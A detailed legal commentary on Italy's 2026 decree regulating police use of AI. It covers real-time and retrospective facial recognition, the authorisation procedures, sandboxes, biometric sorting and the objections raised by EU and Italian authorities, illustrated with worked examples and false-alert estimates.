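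The opposite view seems stronger to the extent that Article 1(3) is about duties "for" systems and models, such as how a developer must build them, rather than how police officers prepare their own orders. Parliament had also asked for dedicated rules on police AI, and rules that added nothing would hardly meet that request. The lawyer Francesco Paolo Micozzi told a committee of the lower house that the draft did not fully meet parliament's criteria, in evidence published as *Relazione per l'audizione* (2026). Article 3(7) is harder to square with this view, because it refers to the article that contains the review duty. A court could reconcile that duty with Article 3(7) by treating it as a specific exception to the general clause, but it would have to strain the wording.

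Someone challenging a police measure should therefore rely on Legislative Decree 51/2018, the data protection law for the police, as well as Decree 160/2026. Decree 51/2018 already forbids decisions that harm a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless EU law or a specific legal provision authorises them, and it does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. However, a force can argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an officer signed the order. The review duty would close that gap by requiring a qualified person to check the output and leave a record.

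### Building and testing police AI

Articles 4 to 6 follow the review duty in the same chapter. NT+ Diritto's *Dalle collaborazioni alla formazione*, a commentary on the published decree, describes them as the rules that determine the quality of everything else. It shows that Articles 4 and 5 kept their numbers and headings from the draft. The details below come from the draft.

Under Article 4, police forces can develop AI with universities, research bodies and companies. The contract must prevent the partner from receiving sensitive operational data, meaning data on police work that could damage criminal proceedings if disclosed. It must also prevent the partner from using a system trained for the police, even indirectly, for commercial or other outside purposes. The parties can negotiate who owns the software and the research results, but the police always own any model trained on sensitive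 operational data.

For example, a university might help the Guardia di Finanza build a model that detects suspicious invoices. Since the university cannot receive the case files, the force would have to train the model on its own computers or give the researchers artificial data. The researchers might keep the rights to their method if the contract allows it, but they could not license the finished model to a bank.

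Article 5 deals with regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where developers test AI systems under the authorities' supervision before putting them into use. The AI Act lets developers reuse personal data in a sandbox under strict conditions, but requires a specific legal basis when the purpose is law enforcement. Article 5 provides that basis, including for data on crimes and other sensitive data. Under the AI Act's conditions, which still apply, developers may use personal data only if anonymous or artificial data would be inadequate, and they must keep the test environment isolated and delete the personal data afterwards. Tests also must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data they use. If the invoice model flags a real company during a test, the Guardia di Finanza cannot open a case against its owner based on that result.

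SIAP says that, after the official opinions on the draft, the government clarified the data protection authority's powers over sandboxes and over the use of sensitive operational data for research and testing. The clarification matters because the police keep exclusive control of that data under the draft, so few outsiders can check how they use it.

### Sorting biometric data

Police may want software to sort thousands of lawfully obtained photographs, for instance by hair colour or visible tattoos, before they look for a suspect. The AI Act bans inferring people's race, beliefs, trade union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

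Article 7 of the draft attaches four conditions to that exemption:

- The sorting must not aim to infer any of the forbidden characteristics.
- It must serve a comparison, a search or another lawful activity, and only for police purposes.
- It must not be the only basis for a decision with legal effects on a person.
- The force must take measures to prevent anyone from reusing the data or results for an incompatible purpose.

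The first condition is weaker than it looks because it depends on the aim of the sorting. If a witness describes a woman in a headscarf, the police can say that they are filtering the photographs by clothing to find her, but the resulting folder will contain mostly Muslim women. Using it to find the woman described is probably lawful. If the police kept the folder and searched it again whenever they were interested in Muslims, they would defeat the purpose of the ban, and the fourth condition would then matter most. The draft lets the force choose the preventive measures, and the simplest would be to delete the folder once the search is over.

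## Getting permission for real-time biometric identification

Officers can use AI to transcribe an interview or sort stored photographs without asking anyone outside their force. But they need permission from a prosecutor or a judge to compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a database. Before the decree, they could not do this. In March, Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, noted that searching recorded video was then the only biometric identification that could be used in Italy, because live identification fell under an EU ban.

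### The EU ban and its three exceptions

The ban, in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, covers police use in places open to the public, such as streets, stations and stadiums. Police cannot avoid it by examining the footage a minute late, since the AI Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays. Live identification is lawful only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
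- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the AI Act, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, if national law punishes that offence with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, environmental crime and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons, but not ordinary theft. Police therefore cannot use live facial recognition to catch pickpockets at a station, even if they have photographs of the suspects.

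Besides having a listed purpose, the police must be looking for a specific person. Whoever authorises the search must weigh the harm it could prevent against its effects on everyone whose face the cameras capture, and the permission must limit the time, the place and the people sought. Member states can make these conditions stricter but cannot relax them, as the lawyer Franco Giampà explains in Corriere della Calabria's *Riconoscimento facciale, «la sfida è proteggere la sicurezza senza sacrificare le libertà»* (2026).

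Italy divided the exceptions between two procedures. Article 8 of the decree covers prevention and missing people, and the new Article 359-ter of the Code of Criminal Procedure covers criminal investigations. The procedural details below come from the explanatory report that the government sent to the Senate with the draft, except where an account of the final version is named.

### Preventing an attack or finding a missing person

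Article 8 of the draft allows the police to search for someone whose name they don't know, because the person sought only has to be "identified or identifiable". For example, if they learn that a man who has posted videos threatening a Christmas market is on his way to the city, they can search for him even if they have only his face from the videos.

Only the questore, the provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of certain central police services can request permission. They must send the request, with reasons, to the chief public prosecutor in the main city of the judicial district where the need arose.

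If the prosecutor agrees, the order must also give reasons and state the purpose, the duration, the area and the people sought. It can last up to fifteen days, and the prosecutor can extend it for further periods of the same length. The explanatory report mentions no limit on the number of extensions. Police could therefore use live recognition throughout a month-long market, provided the prosecutor had reason to think the threat was continuing.

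The police may compare passing faces only with a database suited to the search. They can fill it from existing police databases or from images they obtained lawfully, such as the man's own videos. Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026) confirms that the published decree bans biometric databases built by indiscriminate collection from the web. Under the version the cabinet approved in August, the police must create a separate temporary database for each search and delete it afterwards, according to Fanpage's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull’IA*.

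#### When there is no time to ask

If waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm, the police can start using the system before the prosecutor authorizes it. They must tell the prosecutor beforehand, but can do so by phone. They then have twenty-four hours to submit a formal request, and the prosecutor has another twenty-four to decide. The police could therefore search a crowd for two days before the prosecutor rules on the request. They would be wise to write down what they told the prosecutor, because otherwise nobody can check later whether the situation was urgent.

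If the police lack authorisation, break the conditions or miss a deadline, they must stop the identification and delete the data and the results, and they may not use either in any proceedings.

Even lawful results can only direct an investigation and cannot serve as evidence at trial. The draft borrows this rule from preventive wiretapping, which Italian police can use to avert serious crimes before any criminal case exists. If a camera recognises the man near the market, officers can stop him and may find a knife. The prosecution then has to build its case on the knife, the videos and the witnesses, without the facial match.

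### Can a prosecutor authorise a preventive search alone?

Accounts of the final version seem to disagree about who must authorise live recognition. Fanpage reports that it always needs a prosecutor's prior authorisation. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a double check by prosecutor and judge. *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (NT+ Diritto, 2026) refers to the "judicial authority", which doesn't settle the question because in Italy the term covers both.

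The decree probably lets a prosecutor alone authorise preventive use, as the draft did. In a criminal investigation, the draft has the prosecutor ask and a judge decide. Vinciguerra's "double check" describes the investigative procedure well, and Fanpage's account fits the preventive one. Domani (2026) quotes Nello Rossi, a former magistrate who analysed the decree in the legal journal Questione Giustizia, as writing that authorisations rest on the prosecutor "and/or" the preliminary investigations judge. That wording would be odd if the law always required a judge. These sources are weaker evidence than the text of Article 8 in the Official Gazette, which a defence lawyer should read before relying on this interpretation.

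Whether the prosecutor should have this power is more contentious. An expert who gave evidence to a committee of the lower house called it the critical point of Article 8 (Camera dei deputati, 2026). The expert also noted that the government plainly modelled the procedure on preventive wiretaps, which prosecutors already authorise.

The AI Act requires permission from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government, so they appear to qualify. But in 2021 the EU Court of Justice held in an Estonian case, *Prokuratuur*, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. Italy changed its law that year so that a judge authorises this access.

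The government could reply that a preventive search has no investigation for a prosecutor to direct and no defendant. That is true when the police are looking for a lost child, but it is less convincing for the man at the market, because the same prosecutor's office may be charging him within hours. The 2021 judgment does not settle the question, because it concerned a different EU law, but a defendant could cite it when asking an Italian court to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

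### Finding a suspect or a fugitive under Article 359-ter

In a criminal investigation, the prosecutor requests real-time biometric identification and a judge normally has to authorise it. The explanatory report calls the judge's authorisation the essential safeguard because the tool is so intrusive, and cites the Constitutional Court's case law on investigative methods that affect privacy. TecnoAndroid (2026), a technology news site, confirms that these rules are in the published Article 359-ter.

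Under Article 359-ter, investigators can look for a known suspect or confirm that a person on camera is the suspect. They can also locate a suspect whose name they do not know, such as a gunman whose face appears on a bank's security camera. The article also covers searches for fugitives, meaning people evading pre-trial custody or a prison sentence, and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.

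For suspects, the offence must be on the Annex II list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The AI Act already contains the four-year threshold, although the explanatory report presents it as an Italian addition. According to Studio Cataldi, there must also be enough evidence against the suspect, so investigators cannot use live recognition to look for people they do not already suspect.

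Italy could have chosen a shorter list of offences. One set of recommendations to parliament, also published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), discusses excluding drug trafficking from real-time identification. Drug cases are so common that they could easily become the main use of a power presented as exceptional.

#### How long can the order last?

The draft allowed fifteen days, which the judge could extend by giving reasons. TecnoAndroid reports that the published article sets a limit of one week, which can also be extended. Since the fifteen-day limit comes from the draft, the one-week limit is the one to follow in criminal investigations. TecnoAndroid's figure may be wrong, though, because it is not a legal publication and could have confused this limit with the decree's seven-day limit for storing certain images. A prosecutor can avoid the problem by requesting seven days, which is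 valid under either limit, and applying for an extension if necessary.

For preventive searches, the fifteen-day limit is known only from the draft. The government may have shortened that one too.

#### Urgent investigations

The urgent procedure resembles the one for wiretaps. Police officers can start the search themselves, but must send the request to the prosecutor within twelve hours. The prosecutor has twenty-four hours to ask the judge to confirm it, and the judge has forty-eight hours to decide.

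The explanatory report does not specify when each period starts. If the periods run consecutively, police could use the system for eighty-four hours before a judge rules, and the request might reach the judge thirty-six hours after the search began, although the AI Act requires it within twenty-four. The safest course would be for the police to call the prosecutor at once and for the prosecutor to write to the judge the same day.

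#### What happens to unlawful results

Under paragraph 8 of the draft article, a court cannot use results that investigators obtained outside the permitted cases, or in breach of the rules on the order's content and on urgency. Investigators must also delete the data, unless it is the object or means of a crime.

This sanction is narrower than it looks because the paragraph refers to the rules on orders and urgent searches, but not to the rule on which databases investigators may use or the duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights. To apply the sanction to a search that used an unlawful database, a defence lawyer would have to argue that the search falls outside the permitted cases altogether. That argument is reasonable, but the article could have made it unnecessary by mentioning the database rule.

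The sanction also gives fugitives little protection. Suppose the police find a convicted robber through a search that no judge approved. The match is unusable, but nobody needs it, because the robber already has a sentence to serve and his fingerprints will identify him. He will almost certainly stay in prison. In such cases, only disciplinary action or a complaint to the data protection authority would give the police a reason to follow the procedure.

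### When both routes seem to fit

A kidnapped child is both a missing person under Article 8 and a victim of abduction under Article 359-ter, so either article could cover the search. A prosecutor can authorise it under Article 8, probably alone, but Article 359-ter requires a judge.

Article 8 of the draft applies without prejudice to Article 359-ter. This most naturally means that once there is a criminal investigation into the kidnapping, the investigators must go to the judge. Article 8 would then mainly serve cases without a suspected crime, such as a patient with dementia who has walked out of a hospital. But Article 8 also names victims of kidnapping, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and such cases nearly always involve a criminal investigation. For those words to have any effect, the police must sometimes be able to choose between the two articles. A court might let them use Article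 8 to rescue the child but require Article 359-ter if they want evidence against the kidnapper.

### Assessments, records and notice

Article 9 of the draft applies to both routes. Before using a system, the police must assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 5 of the AI Act, which already applies, makes this assessment a condition of lawful use, so the police must do it even though the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. Fanpage reports that the police also need a data protection assessment.

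Each use must leave a log that nobody can alter, and the police must keep it for five years. Under the AI Act, the log must record at least when the search started and ended, which database the system used, the images that led to a match, and who checked the results. The logs are open only to authorities that verify whether the use was lawful, carry out internal checks or deal with criminal proceedings.

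The police must also notify the data protection authority after using the system, but only once the prosecutor or judge has cleared the notice, which must not contain sensitive operational data. To protect an investigation, the prosecutor or judge can delay the notice for three months and extend the delay once, by another three. The draft also permits a single notice for several similar searches. The authority might therefore learn about a week of scanning half a year later, in a notice that also covers other searches.

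### A fugitive at a railway station

Suppose a man sentenced to nine years for armed robbery has disappeared. An informant tells the Carabinieri that he will take a train from Bologna's main station in the next week. The prosecutor asks the preliminary investigations judge for permission to use real-time biometric identification to look for him there.

TecnoAndroid lists what the judge's order has to state: the offence, the purpose, the person sought, the area and the duration. In its account of the draft, Il Riformista's *Algoritmi che leggono i volti, banche dati che archiviano* (2026) adds that the request has to specify the databases and the technology. A careful order might read roughly as follows:

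- **Offence and purpose:** armed robbery, and the enforcement of a final sentence of nine years.
- **Reasons:** the informant's tip, why it is credible, and why officers with a photograph could not cover a station with several entrances.
- **Person:** the convicted man, and nobody else.
- **Database:** two police photographs of him, taken on stated dates.
- **Area:** the cameras at the entrances and on the platforms, but not those in the square outside.
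- **Duration:** seven days from six o'clock on Monday morning, and only while trains are running.
- **Technology:** the name and version of the software, and the similarity score at which it raises an alert.
- **Afterwards:** immediate deletion of the faces that do not match, and a report to the judge.

The sources on the decree don't mention the last item, but a judge who must weigh the consequences for every traveller has good reason to include it. After an alert, an officer compares the images before anyone approaches the traveller, and police cannot make an arrest based on the match alone.

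#### How many alerts would be false?

If 100,000 people pass the cameras and the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alerts. If the fugitive passes once, he adds at most one true alert. More than 99 per cent of the alerts would then be for innocent travellers, even though the software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the innocent people it scans.

A British test found much lower rates. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's measurement institute, published a test of the software that police in London and South Wales were using. Volunteers walked past police cameras, and the testers knew whose faces were on the watchlist. The software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the list, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. It recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the list.

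More recently, London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among just over three million faces detected in actual deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The force calculated its false alert rate by dividing the number of alerts that turned out to be for the wrong person by the number of faces its cameras detected.

| Source of the rate | False alerts per passer-by | Expected among 100,000 people |
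|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 2023 test, 10,000 faces on the list | 1 in 6,000 | About 17 |
| 2023 test, 1,000 faces on the list | 1 in 60,000 | About 2 |
| London deployments, 2024–2025 | About 1 in 310,000 | About 0.3 |

At the London rate, and with an 89 per cent chance of recognising the fugitive on a single visit, roughly three alerts in four would be correct, provided he comes. If the informant was wrong, every alert would be false.

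Longer lists produce more false alerts. In the 2023 test, a list with ten times as many faces produced ten times as many. The London police search for thousands of people at once, so a list with one robber on it should produce far fewer false alerts than theirs. The Carabinieri could then require a lower similarity score, which would catch him more often but also flag more people who merely look like him. In a search this narrow, the more likely failure is that the system misses him, for example because he is wearing a cap.

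The London figures have weaknesses too. A deployment cannot show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows who they were. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were Black, although ten cases are too few to establish a rate. None of these numbers necessarily applies to other software, older photographs or badly lit platforms. A judge in Bologna should ask for results from the system and similarity score the Carabinieri intend to use.

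### Everyone who passes is scanned

The order for the robber names one man, but the software has to measure every face at the entrance to check for a match. Il Riformista considers this the central issue. In a commentary, it argues that live recognition turns a person's mere presence in public into data for the police to examine. It calls for a ban on biometric collection at demonstrations, immediate deletion of faces that do not match, and regular audits by the data protection authority.

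The article objects in particular that the police can keep the data for seven days, long enough to reconstruct people's movements and acquaintances. In the draft, though, the seven-day limit is in Article 10, which concerns recorded images. For live identification, the draft refers to the general retention periods for police data, and the explanatory report mentions no duty to delete non-matching faces immediately. The concern is still valid, and an order requiring the police to delete those faces immediately would address much of it without hindering the search.

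L'Eco Vicentino's *Il Governo accelera sul riconoscimento facciale con l'IA* (2026) reports the interior minister's reply that human officers would always make the final decisions. This helps a traveller whom the software wrongly flags, but it doesn't address the objection to scanning the other 99,999.

A better reply is that each search needs a named purpose, a limited area and a magistrate's order, so it cannot lawfully become permanent surveillance of a whole city. How reassuring this is depends on the extensions, and it offers demonstrators limited comfort. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale con IA, come funziona e cosa dice il decreto* (2026) gives squares, stadiums and marches as examples of places where the draft would allow live identification. The police cannot scan a march to find out who is there. But if they had good reason to expect the robber at a march, an order to look for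 him would mean scanning every protester's face, and some people might stay at home because of it. The AI Act requires the magistrate to weigh this kind of effect, and in most cases the police could arrest him somewhere else.

### Can a defendant contest the match?

In June the criminal lawyers' union also objected that the draft lacked adequate safeguards against opaque evidence. NT+ Diritto reports that the union wanted algorithmic results to be scientifically explainable, verifiable and open to refutation. The union warned that courts may otherwise rely on results that neither the parties nor the judge can fully check.

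The strength of this objection depends on what the prosecution wants to prove. The robber in Bologna has little to contest, since the match only led the police to him. But suppose the software identifies a murder suspect at the station an hour after the killing, and the police arrive too late to stop him. At trial, the prosecution uses the match to show that he was in Bologna. The defence needs the camera image, the similarity score, the alert threshold and the software's error rates for images of that quality. It might also want to know whether other people in the crowd scored nearly as high.

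The logs would contain some of this, and they are available for criminal proceedings. But the minimum log content required by the AI Act does not include the software's error rates, and a manufacturer may claim that its testing data is a trade secret. Paragraph 8 excludes only results that investigators obtained unlawfully, so it does not cover a match that was obtained lawfully but is wrong.

A simpler option for the defence is to have the judge look at the recording and an expert in facial comparison examine it without the software. The opacity of the algorithm matters less if the image is clear enough for this. If the image is too poor for a human expert to reach a conclusion, a court should hesitate to convict on the software's result. The union's concern is most serious for these poor images, which the draft left judges to deal with under the ordinary rules on evidence.

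### What the Interior Ministry still has to decide

Under Article 9(5) of the draft, the interior minister sets the technical standards in a decree adopted jointly with the justice minister, after consulting the data protection authority and the national AI authorities. The decree must set the minimum reliability and accuracy of real-time systems, the methods for monitoring their performance and bias, the security measures, and the minimum information that requests for authorisation must contain.

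In his main criticisms of this arrangement, Rossi objects to the ministry's wide room to supplement the law and doubts that people can effectively supervise systems designed without built-in limits. The second criticism makes the first more serious, because if an officer watching a screen cannot realistically restrain the software, the technical requirements have to, and the ministry in charge of the police writes them. Giampà similarly thinks the draft's safeguards will work if the implementing decrees contain strict accuracy measures, transparency duties and audit powers, but not if the decrees are vague or late.

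The statute could have set a maximum rate of false alerts or required the ministry to publish test results, although the government can fairly argue that parliament should not set error rates by statute when software changes every few months. The AI Act's accuracy requirements are among the postponed high-risk duties, so until December 2027 the ministry's decree is the most obvious source of a binding standard.

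Accounts of the decree published since it took effect do not mention that the ministry has issued these standards or that a magistrate has authorised a live search. Domani's newsletter presents the ministry's power as an open concern. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Digitalizzazione della giustizia, Policastro a Capri* (2026) reports that Aldo Policastro, the prosecutor general at the Naples appeal court, told a conference in early October that prosecutors and judges must give these tools the greatest attention. He warned that without limits the tools could become pervasive surveillance, but the article cites no case.

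The absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used the power, since searches are confidential and the data protection authority may be notified months later. If a request reaches a judge before the ministry sets its standards, the judge can still apply Article 359-ter and the AI Act, since the explanatory report does not make the ministerial decree a condition for using the systems. But the judge would have no official accuracy benchmark and could reasonably refuse until the police produce their own test results.

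## Searching recorded images for a suspect after a crime

Article 10 of the decree covers retrospective facial recognition. Cameras record the people who enter a place, and if someone commits a crime there, the police search the recordings to identify the suspect. In a live search, the police already know whom they are looking for before the software starts comparing faces. The rules for retrospective searches are looser than those for live ones, and they caused much of the political dispute over the decree in the summer of 2026. The details below come from the draft published by the Camera dei deputati, except where later sources describe the August or published text.

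### How it differs from a live search

According to Gli Stati Generali's *Approvato il decreto legge sul riconoscimento facciale*, facial recognition software extracts a template, a mathematical representation of the face, from a picture and compares it with the templates in a database. Under EU law, a stored photograph is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data, which has stronger protection, once software processes it in a way that can identify the person. The police can therefore store pictures of a crowd without extracting templates, and the dispute over Article 10 was largely about whether they had to wait for a crime before extracting them.

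The same software can search a live video feed or last week's recording, so the law has to separate the two uses by time. The draft requires enough delay that the search is not "real-time" under the AI Act, but doesn't specify how many minutes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the images were recorded. If officers search for an attacker while he is still there, they may be conducting a live search, which needs a prosecutor's or judge's permission.

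The AI Act permits retrospective identification as a high-risk use. Article 10 of the draft allows it after any offence, including an attempted one, whereas live searches are limited to a list of serious offences. The police could therefore search recorded images for someone who broke a seat.

Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police making a retrospective search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They can obtain it up to forty-eight hours after the search. They do not need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The authorisation requirement is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so it will not bind the police until December 2027. Until then, the main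 limits are in Italian law.

### Which places can link faces to tickets?

Under the draft, a law must already allow video surveillance in the place, and the place or event must raise public order and security needs. The draft does not list any venues, but il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) mentions squares, stadiums and marches. The data protection authority asked the government to specify the places more clearly, according to Avvenire's *Primo stop della Ue al riconoscimento facciale "made in Italy" con l'Ia* (2026). The government does not seem to have done so, since Studio Cataldi describes the published rule as covering "some places and events" with specific security needs.

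The draft also does not specify who decides whether a venue has such needs. In practice it would probably be the questore, whose office receives the equipment. A football club or concert organiser can pay for the system and install it, but must then lend it free of charge to the questore's office, which has exclusive control. Since the draft allows no new public spending, a stadium may get these cameras only if the club is willing to pay.

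At the entrance, the system stores each visitor's face in a local database, with the name and any seat number from the electronic ticket scan. Studio Cataldi confirms that the published decree allows this link. A march has no tickets, so the police would have pictures of the crowd but no names.

Article 10 does not allow clubs to use the cameras to decide whom to admit. In February, Libero.it's *Riconoscimento facciale negli stadi* reported a separate government plan to put facial recognition cameras at every turnstile of the stadiums hosting the Euro 2032 football championship, as an extra identity check. That plan would need its own legal basis, even if the same cameras could serve both purposes.

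The Interior Ministry is responsible for the data. It must assess the risks and consult the data protection authority beforehand. One assessment can cover all similar systems. The draft gives the interior minister three months from the decree's entry into force to regulate how venues collect and store the faces. If the published text kept that deadline, it falls on 30 December 2026.

### Who can order a search?

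The police may search recorded images only after someone has committed or attempted a crime, and only to identify a person who is "already suspected" on the basis of video or photographs and of objective, verifiable facts. A person can be a suspect before anyone knows who he is, such as a man filmed hitting a steward. But the police cannot use the software to check everyone in a stand for a criminal record, because the draft bans untargeted searches.

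Under the draft, the police could authorise the search themselves. The officer whom the questore had put in charge of public order would decide at an event, and the officer investigating the crime would decide elsewhere. La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale, il decreto ai raggi X* objected that this gave control over the searches to the people who should be subject to that control.

The government changed this rule in August. Gli Stati Generali reports that a prosecutor and the preliminary investigations judge must now both check a retrospective search, which il Giornale calls the most significant change in the text. The draft already required both checks for live searches in criminal investigations, so the change must be mainly in Article 10. However, Gli Stati Generali relied on a deputy minister's statements and agency reports because the government had not yet published the text.

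Il Primato Nazionale's *La destra e la trappola della sorveglianza* (2026), written after the decree took effect, describes a narrower rule. The judge authorises certain targeted searches, but the responsible officer can still make a first identification linked to objective elements of a crime. This version is more likely to be correct because it closely follows the exemption in the AI Act.

The most obvious use of Article 10 is to identify an unknown attacker on film. This is a first identification, so it would not need a judge's order. The police would need one if they already knew who the attacker was and wanted to trace him through other recordings, such as those from a railway station. A defence lawyer should check the exact wording of this distinction in the published article, because it determines whether a search without a judge's order was lawful.

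### What can the police compare a face with?

Under the draft, the software compares the suspect's face with the local database of people who entered the venue. Gli Stati Generali adds that the police may use archives they already hold and images they obtained lawfully, but may not create a permanent biometric archive.

Police also cannot use databases built by "untargeted scraping", the draft's term for the indiscriminate, large-scale collection of faces from the internet or security cameras. The best-known such database belongs to Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from websites and social media. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in 2022.

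The Italian rule may go further than the EU ban, which covers AI systems that create or expand scraped databases but does not expressly forbid police to search one that someone else has built. Article 8 of the draft forbids using scraped databases, but only for live preventive searches. The authority asked the government to add the same ban to Article 359-ter, according to NT+ Diritto's *AI Act, Garante Privacy*. Summaries of the published decree describe a general ban on creating scraped databases, so it is unclear whether the ban on using them also covers searches under Article 10.

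In evidence published by the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, one expert told a committee that the stadium database would itself be illegal scraping. The argument had some force against the draft, under which software would have extracted biometric data from camera images of everyone at the gate. The government could answer that using a camera at one entrance, with a seven-day limit on the data, is hardly indiscriminate, large-scale collection. The objection is weaker after the August changes because, until a crime occurs, the venue keeps only pictures.

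### An assault in the stands

Suppose a man scans his ticket at the gate of a football match attended by 40,000 people. A camera takes his picture, and the database stores it with the ticket holder's name and seat number. If il Giornale's account of the decree's final text is right, no software measures his face at this stage.

During the second half, a man in the north stand breaks a steward's jaw. A security camera films the attack, but nobody recognises him and he leaves with the crowd. That evening the officer in charge of public order has a crime and a suspect on film, so she can order a first identification.

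The software measures the attacker's face to make a template. To find a match, it also has to make templates of the faces in the stored pictures, including those of people who had nothing to do with the assault. The officer can reduce the number of people affected by searching only pictures from the gates that lead to the north stand. The software then returns the most similar faces, and an officer compares them with the film.

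The best match is the picture from gate 12. Under the draft, no decision with adverse legal effects can rest on the match alone, so the police need further evidence before they arrest the man or ban him from stadiums. The name on the ticket does not confirm the match, because it comes from the same database record as the picture. It may also be someone else's name, if a friend gave the attacker the ticket. The seat number is more useful, because if the film shows the attacker leaving that seat before the assault, the police have evidence that does not depend on the software. His clothes or a witness could also help.

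Italian law allows police to arrest someone for violence at a sporting event up to forty-eight hours later if video clearly shows what the person did. That deadline is a good reason to search quickly, but the rule against relying solely on a match from the search still applies.

At ten past two the following Sunday, the database automatically deletes the picture from gate 12, along with the name and seat. The police can keep anything already in the case file, subject to the ordinary retention periods for police data. A log of each search remains for five years, as with live searches.

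#### What if the steward reports the crime on day eight?

Suppose instead that the camera missed the attack, and the steward leaves hospital and reports it on the Monday of the following week. A spectator gives the police a clear phone video of the attacker. By then, the database has deleted every face from the match, so the police can no longer find the picture of him taken at the gate.

The police could still compare the phone video with their own archive of photographs, but this would help only if the attacker is already in it. The club may also have ticket sales records that show who bought the seats near the assault, and officers could compare those people's identity photographs with the video by eye. This would take longer and would miss an attacker who used someone else's ticket.

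Reporting on day six is risky too, because the draft doesn't pause the deletion deadline when a victim reports a crime. The police still have to finish the search before Sunday afternoon. A prosecutor might try to seize the database as evidence, but keeping 40,000 people's pictures to investigate one assault would defeat the purpose of the deletion rule. Seizing only the pictures from the relevant gates would be easier to justify. A victim should report quickly and ask the police to search before the deadline.

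### S.A.R.I. and the moratorium

Italian police were searching recorded images long before this decree. Their system is S.A.R.I. (*Sistema automatico di riconoscimento immagini*, or automatic image recognition system). MOW's *Chi è che fornisce i sistemi di sorveglianza e chi ci guadagna* names its developer as Reco 3.26, a small company in Lecce. Its Enterprise version compares a picture of an unknown person with the photographs in the police identification database, which covers millions of people. The data protection authority accepted this version in 2018 because it automated searches officers already made by hand.

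The Real Time version would have compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The authority rejected it on 25 March 2021 because no law provided a sufficient basis for it and because it would have processed the faces of everyone in view, including people at political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police. The authority saw this as a possible shift from watching particular people to watching everyone. Article 8 and Article 359-ter are the government's answer to the lack of a legal basis, but the problem of processing everyone's faces remains.

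At the end of 2021, parliament temporarily barred public authorities and private companies from installing or using facial recognition cameras in public places. La Notizia describes Italy as the first EU state to do this. The moratorium was due to end on 31 December 2023, but Hermes Center reports that it now runs until 31 December 2027. It exempts police work against crime if the data protection authority gives a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors do not need that opinion when they act in their judicial role.

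The new decree regulates only police use, so the moratorium should continue for everyone else. A city still cannot use facial recognition to catch people who dump rubbish, nor can a supermarket use it to spot shoplifters. The position of a football club that installs cameras under Article 10 is less clear, because the moratorium covers installation as well as use. The sensible reading is that the club may install the cameras for the police but not operate them, which fits the draft's requirement of exclusive police control.

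It is hard to find out how the police have used S.A.R.I. Hermes Center reports that the authorities have repeatedly cited state secrecy when refusing its network's requests for information. It is also unclear whether Article 10 covers an ordinary S.A.R.I. Enterprise search. The draft article deals with video surveillance systems with a facial recognition component, whereas S.A.R.I. can search for a face from any photograph. If Article 10 does not apply, an officer who uploads a phone video from the stadium must follow the general rules on police AI and data protection but does not have to follow the new rules on authorisation.

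### What the European Commission objected to

At the end of July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the AI Act prohibits facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it does not want AI to track where people go every day. The government replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law.

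Regnier's warning was more limited than Italian newspapers suggested when they presented it as a rebuke of the decree. Avvenire reports that he said he did not have all the details of the Italian case and did not want to prejudge it. He stated a general ban without naming an article of the draft that broke it. His description of the ban was also too broad, because it left no room for the exceptions or for retrospective searches. His concern about tracking people's movements still applied to the draft, under which software would have processed everyone's face at the entrance.

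The AI Act requires member states to notify the Commission of their rules on live identification. Padella expected the Commission to examine the decree formally in September, but Italian coverage from October does not mention a result.

### The dispute in Italy

The data protection authority had made a more precise objection two weeks earlier, in its Opinion 531 of 14 July. It gave separate opinions on the two AI decrees, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* confirms that Opinion 531 concerns Decree 160. The opinion was favourable, with conditions. According to the news agency report in Giornale di Brescia's *AI Act, Garante Privacy 'rafforzare le tutele per i dati biometrici'*, the authority considered the generalised processing of visitors' biometric data inconsistent with the AI Act, which allows only targeted retrospective searches. It wanted the police to process faces only in existing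 recordings, and only for a specific operational need.

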